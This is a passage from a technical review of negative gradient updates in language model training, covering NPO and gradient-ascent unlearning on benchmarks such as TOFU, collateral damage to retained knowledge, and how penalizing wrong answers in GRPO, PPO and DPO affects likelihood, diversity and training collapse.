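The theorem measures the drift by how much the new parameters change the logits on the forget set. After t steps, the drift under gradient ascent lies between two constants times t. Under NPO, it lies between two expressions of the form

constant × log(another constant × t + 1)

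Between step 100 and step 10,000, a quantity proportional to t grows a hundredfold, while log(t + 1) only doubles. The fading weight explains the difference. With β = 0.1, once the weight is small, each further drop of 10 in the log-ratio divides the weight by about 2.7, so the next drop of 10 takes about 2.7 times as many steps.

Under NPO, the model still drifts without limit, though slowly, and the loss doesn't show when it matches a retrained model. The theorem also leaves out retained data, so it describes how far the model moves but not how much performance it loses. In a language model, the hidden embeddings also change, and texts in the forget set usually share many words, so their gradients may be far from orthogonal.

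### NPO's results in 2024

In experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over five seeds, NPO gave a better trade-off than gradient ascent on all three TOFU tasks. On the 5% task, only NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss reached that level while largely preserving utility. Its answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, much like those of a retrained model.

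Zhang and colleagues then varied the weight on the retain loss in the 10% task. Utility rose steadily with the weight, as expected. Forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, then declined between 2 and 5. They suggest that a moderate retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which brings the model closer to the retrained one. When the weight is too large, the retain loss probably outweighs the forgetting objective.

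This result depends on how the benchmark defines success. If the goal were to make the forgotten answers as improbable as possible, a term that preserves sentence structure could only hinder it. Zhang and colleagues found that on the forget set, KL divergence from the original model settled at a moderate level under NPO but grew extremely large under gradient ascent. They therefore advise against maximizing this divergence, which some earlier methods did.

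With larger retain weights, of 5 and 12, NPO could forget 50% and 90% of the authors while keeping forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. Methods that trained the model to answer "I don't know" had a different side effect. The models began to give that answer to common-sense questions too.

### Where NPO still does damage

Later studies found larger losses. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use no retain data. The table shows the utility of Llama-2-7B.

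| | After forgetting 5% | After forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.29 |

NPO avoided total collapse, but its utility fell by more than half on the larger task. Its forget quality was far below 0.05 on both tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported success on the 5% task. One likely reason for the difference is that they reported each method at its best epoch out of ten, while the runs in *GRU* stopped after five epochs, when a method may perform much worse than at its best.

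*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports a loss of general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.7% after NPO and to 42.6% after Gradient Difference. Random guessing would score about 25%. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set instead of lowering its log-probability, scored 57.5%. The paper describes NPO's loss as growing without bound, like gradient ascent's, but the formula rules this out. The paper's other explanation, that the model can reduce r by raising the logits of unrelated tokens, is more plausible. This makes the forgotten text less likely without making a sensible alternative more likely.

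Even with NPO's fading weight, a model can keep losing utility after forgetting levels off. In one test in *IMU* (2025), NPO quickly cut accuracy on the forget set to about 2.4%, where it stabilized, but utility kept falling, from 92.0% to 85.9%.

The weight can also favour the wrong examples. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues found that NPO tended to give high weights to examples whose removal did little harm to other data, which helps explain its advantage over gradient ascent. But these examples often contributed little to forgetting. Some others received middling weights, between 0.4 and 0.6, although removing them was predicted to do a lot of harm. The weight is calculated from the forgotten text alone, so it doesn't measure the effect on other data.

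*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points to the lack of a positive signal, meaning that NPO's loss contains no example of a good replacement answer. Training may still move steadily towards some answer. In their work on negative learning, Wang and colleagues took the responses of a fully trained NPO model and estimated, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the next NPO update would make those responses more likely. On TOFU's 5% task, the updates did so throughout training in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The updates therefore had a consistent direction, but the method can't determine whether the final responses were any good.

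### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

TOFU was still the standard test for language model unlearning in December 2025, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). Among other benchmarks, MUSE covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and *LUME*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, combines invented short novels, invented biographies with sensitive details, and biographies of real people. The range matters because a model learns TOFU's facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, but may have learned real facts from many documents during pretraining.

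Maini and colleagues used Gradient Difference to train Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. During this training, the model's answers about the remaining fictitious authors deteriorated sharply. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about world facts hardly changed.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this pattern on Wikipedia passages that the models had probably seen in pretraining. They sorted the passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They ran gradient ascent, NPO and a third method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To check whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, they also used multiple-choice questions about the passages to test the Llama models trained with gradient ascent. The table shows these results and the perplexity ratios from the same test.

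| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic, not in the forget set | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage is smaller on topics further from the forgotten one, but it still reaches unrelated topics. Perplexity on unrelated passages more than doubled, yet accuracy on them fell by only 2.8 points. Much of the perplexity increase may therefore reflect lost wording rather than lost facts. Accuracy on the forget set fell by only 9.3 points, so this run damaged other topics without removing most of the knowledge it targeted.

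NPO looked much milder than gradient ascent. NPO and the third method raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 5.2 for gradient ascent in the main Llama experiment. But they also forgot less by this measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage each method would do for the same amount of forgetting.

Nearness depends on the model's representations, as in Ren and Sutherland's kernel account of how an update spreads. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found that gradient ascent in image classifiers did most of its damage to images whose representations were close to those of the forget set. An average over all retained images can hide this damage. Fine-tuning on retained images reduced it, but a wrong target for the forgotten images could still spread errors to their neighbours. The paper proposes using the predictions of a small model trained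 on nearby retained images as the target instead, whereas gradient ascent has no target.

### Forgetting selected words

Most of the words in a private or copyrighted text are ordinary. In a sentence stating where an author was born, the model may only need to forget the place name, but gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the whole sentence. When training dialogue models to avoid insults, He and Glass met the same problem and dealt with it by not penalizing a fixed list of common words.

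In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) use context to sort words into general and unwanted. In one version, they hide each word in turn and have a small language model fill the gap. Words the model predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. In another version, ChatGPT sorts the words directly.

On TOFU's 5% task, ordinary NPO cut the model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the words that ChatGPT had marked as unwanted still reduced utility by 74%. The general words in the forget set became less likely even though the loss no longer penalized them, because training on the unwanted words changed parameters that the general words also depend on.

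Zhou and colleagues therefore added an ordinary training loss on the general words, called a preservation loss. This kept those words likely and made utility fall much more slowly. They also replaced NPO's ratio of probabilities with a difference in logits. For an unwanted word with logit z, the new loss depends on z_ref − z, so its direct effect is to lower that logit without raising any others. The other logits can still change because they are computed from the same hidden embedding.

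In theory, a model could satisfy this loss by lowering every logit by the same amount, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the full method was about as effective at unlearning as the NPO-based versions and kept most of the model's utility.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues instead automatically adjust how strongly training lowers each token's probability. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's loss by a power of its current probability, so the effect on a token weakens as its probability falls. Token-wise NPO applies the NPO weight to each token separately. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, where every method also used a KL term on the retain set. The first two columns score how much of a text's content the model still holds.

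| | Forget set | Retained authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The token-level methods removed more of the forget set than NPO did and preserved much more of the rest. But they still lost about 40% of the score on retained authors, a loss that doesn't show up in the utility score. They also did worse than NPO on forget quality. Token-wise NPO got the same very low value as the model before unlearning, so the statistical test could still easily distinguish it from a retrained model. Wang and colleagues were aiming to remove the content fully, and their results show that a method can remove content without making the model resemble a retrained one.

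Token weights alone don't remove the need for retain data. In *GRU*'s comparison without retain data, weighted gradient ascent kept a utility of 0.44 on the 5% task but only 0.12 on the 10% task.

### When forgetting and retaining conflict

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still describes combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set as a common approach. When the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions, adding them can make the model forget too little, lose too much of what it should retain, or both. *CURE* (2026) reports such conflicts in a Llama-2 model that recommends films, where the direction of training switched frequently in the early steps of an existing unlearning method.

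The *GRU* method removes the conflicting part of each update. Let g_u be the gradient of the forgetting loss and g_r the gradient of the loss on retained data. A small step against g_u raises the retain loss when their inner product is negative. In that case, Wang and colleagues replace g_u with

g_u − (⟨g_u, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

which is at right angles to g_r. If g_u is (3, −2) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). For a small step size s, the original step would lower the forgetting loss by 13s and raise the retain loss by 2s. The corrected one lowers the forgetting loss by 9s and leaves the retain loss unchanged. Protecting the retained data therefore costs about 30% of the progress on forgetting in this step.

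This trade-off can't always be avoided. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that along any direction where the two gradients conflict strongly enough, an update that improves one goal must worsen the other. If the gradients are exactly opposed, *GRU*'s correction leaves no update, and Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a different batch from the forget set. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) tries to prevent conflicts by steering training towards parameters where the gradients agree, and its tests on image data suggest this can work.

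*GRU*'s protection is also only approximate. It holds for small steps, so Wang and colleagues limit the size of each update. Their estimate of g_r comes from small batches, so they average it over recent batches. Small errors can still add up over many steps.

On TOFU, the correction improved both utility and forget quality for every method tested. For gradient ascent on the 5% task, the logarithm of the forget quality rose from −16.9 to −3.5, but the forget quality was still below the 0.05 threshold. The correction weakens the forgetting update, yet forgetting improved, which makes sense if the main problem was overshooting. This also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a moderate retain loss helped.

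### What a retain set leaves unprotected

A retain loss measures the model's predictions only on the examples in the retain set. If those examples are all biographies, a model that has lost its ability to do arithmetic can have the same retain loss as one that hasn't. A KL term on the retain set and the gradient correction in *GRU* have the same limit. Because parameters are shared, these methods may also partly protect performance on similar text, but they don't guarantee that the model keeps abilities the examples don't use.

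TOFU makes this easy to overlook because its retain set of fictitious authors closely resembles both the forget set and part of the test. Maini and colleagues expect suitable retain sets to be hard to find in real applications. Wang and colleagues devised a variant of *GRU* for cases with no retain data. It computes a separate update for each text to be forgotten and uses the other forget texts to limit that update's side effects. On the 10% task, it kept a utility of 0.47, versus 0.29 for NPO. The forget texts can represent general language, but they are no more likely than a biased retain set to include arithmetic.

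Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) show how misleading a narrow retain set can be in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget 50 harmful texts about subjects such as weapons and drugs, with the TruthfulQA questions as the retain set. They then wrote harmless questions around keywords from the harmful texts. For example, if a text mentioned mixing chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

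| | Harmless questions with a score of 1 | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 0.560 | 0.535 |
| Gradient ascent, with KL on the retain set | 75.2% | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Gradient ascent, with a retain loss and random answers | 38.5% | 0.607 | 0.512 |
| NPO, with a retain loss | 31.7% | 0.575 | 0.536 |

Scores on TruthfulQA rose in every case, probably because the models were trained on it. MMLU scores barely changed, yet even the best method gave useless answers to almost a third of the harmless questions. In a separate test with another model and biology texts, RMU lost only about one point on MMLU, but its answers to 45.7% of harmless questions about neighbouring subjects scored 1. RMU may therefore have similar gaps in *Unlearners Can Lie*, despite its good MMLU result there.

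Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless prompts that would make the unlearned models fail. Between 82% and 99% of the resulting test prompts got a score of 1. These results show that the models can fail on prompts well outside the forgotten subject. They don't show how often a user would encounter such failures, because the search selected prompts that had already produced them.

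To fix these failures, Ko and colleagues added the failed prompts to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. They did this three times with the method in the third row of the table. The share of neighbouring questions with a score of 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%, even though the new retain sets included 100 of those questions. Each time, a new search found new failures. The retain set always had 817 examples, so adding failed prompts also meant removing most of the TruthfulQA questions, and a larger set might have worked better.

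Unlearning may damage a model's harmless ways of answering as well as its knowledge of a subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this in models that handle both images and text. It extracts general patterns from the forget set, such as giving step-by-step instructions, and asks for the same pattern on a harmless topic. A retain set of short factual answers might not protect the ability to give such instructions, even if it covered every relevant subject.

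Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They fitted a model to the damage from earlier runs, using features of the forget set and of the text that might be affected, such as their similarity and relative length. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the best version explained 82% of the variation in damage on topics left out of the fitting. The most useful features compared the two sets rather than describing either one alone. Developers could use such predictions to choose which text to add to a retain set, although Su and colleagues tested them only for screening forget sets. The predictions also cover only text that someone has thought to include.

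## Negative updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own good answers usually appear in the same batch as its bad ones, so a separate retain set isn't needed to supply good examples. Training makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. How well the two kinds of update work together depends largely on how similar the answers are.

### How GRPO weighs right and wrong answers

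Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. Score each answer, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it in answers with a negative one. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage.

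If a fraction q of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)).

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

In GRPO, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a rare wrong answer to an easy question gets the strongest downward push. If every answer in a group has the same score, GRPO skips the question. Penalties applied to fresh samples regardless of their scores cancel out on average, but GRPO's don't, because it penalizes only low-scoring answers.

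GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of answers. It tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO stops pushing down the probability of a token in a wrong answer once this ratio falls below a limit, often 0.8.

### Correct steps inside wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although most wrong answers are partly correct. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The right answer is nine. One response listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight. GRPO lowers the probability of that whole response, including the correct list of primes.

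If right answers contain the same step, the pushes partly cancel. A sentence that opens all eight answers gets no net push. But if six of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If a correct step then follows the same text in three right answers and both wrong ones, the net push on it is 3 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, or about −1.7, so it becomes less likely. That may be harmless if the other three right answers use an equally good route, which now becomes more likely.

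When the preceding text differs, the updates affect each other only through shared parameters. Deng and colleagues extend the hidden-embedding analysis of Razin and colleagues to groups of answers. They predict that penalizing a token in a wrong answer does the most harm when the model represents the text before it much like the text before tokens in right answers. In the example, "prime", "odd" and "intersection" were among the tokens with the highest predicted harm.

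### Lazy likelihood displacement

To measure the effect of a single update, Deng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they took one GRPO step, recorded how much the log-probability of the right answers changed, and reset the model. They then repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero, so that the model trained only on right answers.

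Under full GRPO, right answers to many questions became only slightly more likely. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, right answers became less likely on a substantial share of the questions. Training on right answers alone raised their probability much more, often several times as much on the questions where full GRPO had raised it least. Those questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly correct, or that reached the correct result in the wrong format.

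The paper calls this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a right answer y⁺ when

log p_after(y⁺ | x) < log p_before(y⁺ | x) + ε

for some small ε that is zero or positive. The definition is broader than ordinary likelihood displacement because it includes right answers that become slightly more likely.

Larger likelihood gains didn't lead to better results over a full training run. GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 19.1% to 41.1%, while training on right answers alone raised it to 39.8%. About half of the 1.3-point gap comes from one question on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, so the two methods were close. Even in the single-update test, some of this model's right answers gained more likelihood with negative updates than without them.

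Deng and colleagues therefore kept the negative updates but reduced the penalty on the tokens with the highest predicted harm. In the single-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens made right answers gain more than under GRPO, while removing it on the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and training data. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% in Qwen2.5-3B, came from six extra correct answers on two small competition sets, while scores on two of the three larger benchmarks fell.

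Discarding nearly correct answers could waste useful data. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model more than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Training against the answers that reveal the most about a mistake may therefore also discourage the most correct steps.

A small gain for the sampled right answers can also be useful, because it leaves probability for other right answers. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) scored each token in both right and wrong answers by its effect on the likelihood of right answers. A small share of the tokens accounted for most of the effect, and training on those alone worked about as well as GRPO. Giving more weight to tokens that raised this likelihood improved the accuracy of the model's most likely answer, while giving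 more to those that lowered it improved the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct.

### How search agents collapse

Displacement is more dangerous when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions by writing search queries, reading the retrieved passages and searching again if necessary. The reward depends on the final answer. The passages remain in the model's context, but the loss covers only the text the model wrote.

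With plain GRPO, all four Qwen2.5 models they trained collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they describe in detail, the decline had three phases:

- **Early stagnation.** The reward rose, but the likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly constant.
- **Steady decay, from about step 60 to step 120.** Correct responses slowly became less likely. The reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable, so neither gave any warning.
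- **Acceleration, after about step 120.** The likelihood fell sharply and the gradients grew rapidly. The reward then began to fall, and training collapsed.

Deng and colleagues also ran the single-update test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the sampled questions. The sample was small because it came from the first 50 training questions and excluded those whose responses were all right or all wrong.

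They describe the acceleration as a "death spiral". As responses become less likely, the model's prediction errors on their tokens grow, which makes the gradients larger. After step 80, wrong responses were consistently less likely than correct ones, so especially large errors drove the updates against them. Those updates also made similar correct responses less likely, and the next round started from even lower probabilities.

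The model's entropy rose slowly and then surged before the collapse, whereas the squeezing effect would lower it. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so longer responses or more frequent searching can't explain the surge.

Search makes the problem worse in two ways. First, a wrong final answer often follows a good first query. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalized those queries along with the rest of the response. The likelihood of the first query fell faster than that of the next piece of text, and the model eventually began to write nonsense in the first query. Second, retrieved passages differ from text the model would write itself. The more rounds of searching a response contained, the lower the probability the model assigned to its own text.

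Other researchers have blamed the collapse on differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model, or on very unlikely wrong responses. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why proximal policy optimization (PPO) is more stable in similar settings. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards and can give each token its own advantage. The objection doesn't rule out either cause, and both could add to displacement.

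### A selective penalty on lost likelihood

Their remedy, called LLDS, adds a penalty when useful text becomes less likely. It applies to responses whose advantage is zero or positive, and it treats each action, such as one stretch of reasoning with a search query, separately. For token k of an action, let

dₖ = log p_old(token k) − log p_new(token k)

so that dₖ is positive if the token has become less likely. The penalty for the action is

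- zero, if the sum of all dₖ is zero or negative;
- the sum of the positive dₖ, if the action as a whole has become less likely.

Suppose the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by +0.5, −0.1 and −0.2. The action's log-probability rises by 0.2 overall, so there is no penalty. If the first change is only +0.1, the action's log-probability falls by 0.2, and the penalty is 0.3, the sum of the two decreases. Training averages these penalties over tokens, multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the GRPO loss.

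On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training without the penalty collapsed around step 200. With λ = 0.01 it collapsed around step 220, and with λ = 0.2 it stayed stable past step 500. The table shows the average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with the penalty | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
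| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2% for the 3B base model. That figure matches a baseline of 0.303, from a run on only one of the two training datasets, but their main comparison uses a baseline of 0.312. The result also depends on a variant that reduces the penalty for losses on the final answer, to encourage the model to search more than once. With the standard penalty, the model scored 0.360, a gain of 15.4% over the 0.312 baseline.

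The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so the gains don't only reflect the difference between a working model and a broken one. Much of the benefit may come from being able to train for longer. The runs with different values of λ are good evidence that preventing the loss of likelihood prevents the collapse. They don't show that negative updates are the only cause of that loss, because the penalty counteracts a fall in likelihood from any cause.

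### Training on wrong answers alone

A model trained only on negative updates should do badly if such updates are mainly harmful. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of their training only penalized wrong answers, and another only reinforced right ones.

They measured results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 depends heavily on whether the model can still produce different approaches. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent.

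| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalizing wrong answers achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in accuracy without reducing Pass@256. Reinforcing right answers alone made the model's outputs less varied, and its entropy dropped quickly. Each AIME 2025 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the differences in Pass@256 on that test amount to only a few problems.

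Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax arithmetic that produces the squeezing effect. Penalizing a token raises the probability of any sensible alternatives the model has learned. Tokens the model is almost certain of, such as grammatical ones, hardly change, and updates on a problem stop once the model solves it consistently. Squeezing is strongest when the model gives the penalized token a low probability, but tokens it has just sampled are usually fairly likely.

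Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that how well training on only wrong answers works depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this negative-only training matched a variant of GRPO on Pass@32, though the reward rose less than with training on both right and wrong answers. On a distilled DeepSeek model, training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated under negative-only training, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties on likely tokens, which kept moving probability to irrelevant ones.

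Training on right answers alone also went wrong on Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess the final answer without reasoning step by step. These failures are a reason to use both kinds of update, which leaves the question of how to weight them.

### Which penalties reduce variety

Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute size. More weight on right answers made the reward rise faster but reduced variety, and more weight on wrong answers had the opposite effect. Validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, so both groups found that this model benefits from relatively strong negative updates.

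Strengthening the penalty on the most likely tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while strengthening it on the least likely ones lowered it, as the squeezing account predicts. Tang and colleagues used this finding in a method that gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones. They reduce the extra weight during training because keeping it for too long made performance collapse.

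Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing limits how many new problems a model learns to solve. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and measured Pass@128 on five sets of competition problems. Before training, the average score was 40.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 34.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Their method, also called SPS, alternates GRPO with short rounds of training on the model's earlier responses, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability.

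| Training questions | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, SPS | 7B, GRPO | 7B, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.7% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 36.0% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 37.3% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO lowered Pass@128 in the smaller model but raised it considerably in the larger one. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with a more peaked distribution, which would make squeezing stronger. SPS helped the smaller model consistently, but its results for the larger one were mixed. With 5,000 questions, the larger model's average accuracy on a single attempt was 5.6% with SPS and 8.7% with GRPO.

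The experiment has no matched run without negative updates, so it doesn't establish that they caused the smaller model's losses. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, reinforcing right answers reduced variety most. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on negative updates. Hidden embeddings from different prompts tend to point in similar directions, so reinforcing a token in one context also makes it more likely in others, and the model becomes more confident overall.

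### What endpoint probing measures

Comparing runs with and without negative updates shows their total effect, but not what they do at each stage of training. In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues examined this with a method called endpoint probing:

1. Train the model to the end and collect its responses to new prompts. These are the endpoints.
2. Go back to an earlier checkpoint and compute the gradient of the loss on the endpoints.
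3. Compute the gradient of the training loss separately for its positive and negative parts.
4. Take the inner product of each part's gradient with the endpoint gradient.

A positive score means that a small step on that part of the loss would make the final responses more likely, and a negative score means that it would make them less likely. The scores add up because the gradients do, so if the positive part has a score of 3 and the negative part a score of −4, the whole update has a score of −1. The scores closely tracked the measured effect of single steps in both DPO and PPO.

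NPO's scores were positive throughout training, reflecting the steady movement towards its final responses described earlier. For DPO, the pattern depended on the prompts. On new prompts from the training distribution, the positive part accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses, and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part moved the model towards its final responses early in training, while the negative part moved it away. These effects reversed later in training.

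A part with a negative score can still be useful. Wang and colleagues removed DPO's negative part early in training and, in a separate run, its positive part later. Each part had a negative score when they removed it, but removing either lowered the model's win rate.

In PPO, the positive part of the updates consistently moved the model towards its final responses, and the negative part pushed it away slightly more strongly, so the total was close to zero even though the updates themselves weren't small. GRPO showed a similar pattern when Gemma4-E4B learned to call software functions. Wang and colleagues conclude that negative updates offset positive learning, which is consistent with the idea that negative updates keep the model exploring alternatives.

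Scores below zero could also come from negative updates that displace correct answers, if most of the final responses are correct. Endpoint probing therefore can't distinguish useful exploration from lazy likelihood displacement.

Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the negative part in PPO and GRPO by weakening it periodically, scaling it by a constant, or strengthening it as the model solved more questions completely. For DPO, they gradually shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part. The adjusted methods had higher average scores over three runs than the standard ones in every comparison. Some schedules weaken negative updates and others strengthen them, so the results support tuning their strength but don't favour either direction.

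### Masking and capping negative updates in practice

Some developers limit negative updates selectively to keep large training runs stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes one such rule. Responses can become partly off-policy because the model changes while it trains on a batch of its earlier responses, and because the software that generates responses can give slightly different probabilities from the software used for training. DeepSeek measures the resulting gap in probabilities with a KL divergence. If the gap is above a threshold, it drops the response from the loss when the advantage is negative but keeps it when the advantage is positive.

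DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while wrong responses it would no longer write can mislead or destabilize it. The company found that the rule made some otherwise unstable training runs more stable. This is evidence from a large-scale developer that off-policy negative updates can destabilize training, though it doesn't show that displacement or squeezing is the cause.

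*S^3-R1* (2026), which trains search agents, caps the size of the penalty instead. GRPO multiplies a token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its earlier probability, and for wrong answers it sets no upper limit on that ratio. If a token has an advantage of −1 and is now ten times as likely as before, its term in the objective is −10. With a cap of 3, the term stays at −3 and stops contributing to the gradient. The paper combines this cap with other stabilizing measures, so its overall results don't show how much the cap helps.

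Negative updates can also do harm when the scores are wrong. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate websites and phone apps. Several actions may be valid at a given step, such as clicking a menu or using the search box, but the training data records only the one a demonstrator chose. Standard scoring treats the other valid actions as failures, so reinforcement learning makes them less likely.

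Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of these unreliable negative updates and add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Many recent methods for training reasoning models omit that penalty, but they found it important for agents with ambiguous rewards. Their full method raised the success rate on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, by 15.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The method also included new training data and a modified form of SFT, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from reducing the weight of the negative updates.

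## Regularizers and loss changes that protect preferred answers

The DPO loss allows both responses in a pair to become less likely. To protect the preferred response, researchers have tried adding terms to the loss, penalizing the dispreferred response less, replacing the KL divergence underlying DPO, or changing how training computes each update.

### How large an SFT weight must be

The simplest remedy is an anchor term that applies ordinary SFT to the preferred response:

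loss = DPO loss − λ × log p(y⁺ | x)

DPO gives the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses the same weight, c. The extra term raises the preferred response's weight to c + λ and leaves the dispreferred response's weight at c. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many preference losses differ only in these two weights, w⁺ and w⁻. Whether each response gains or loses probability then depends on the ratio w⁺/w⁻ and on the two gradients.

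In one of the earlier examples, the squared gradient lengths were 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product was 5. A small step then changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

- 4w⁺ − 5w⁻ for the preferred response;
- 5w⁺ − 9w⁻ for the dispreferred response.

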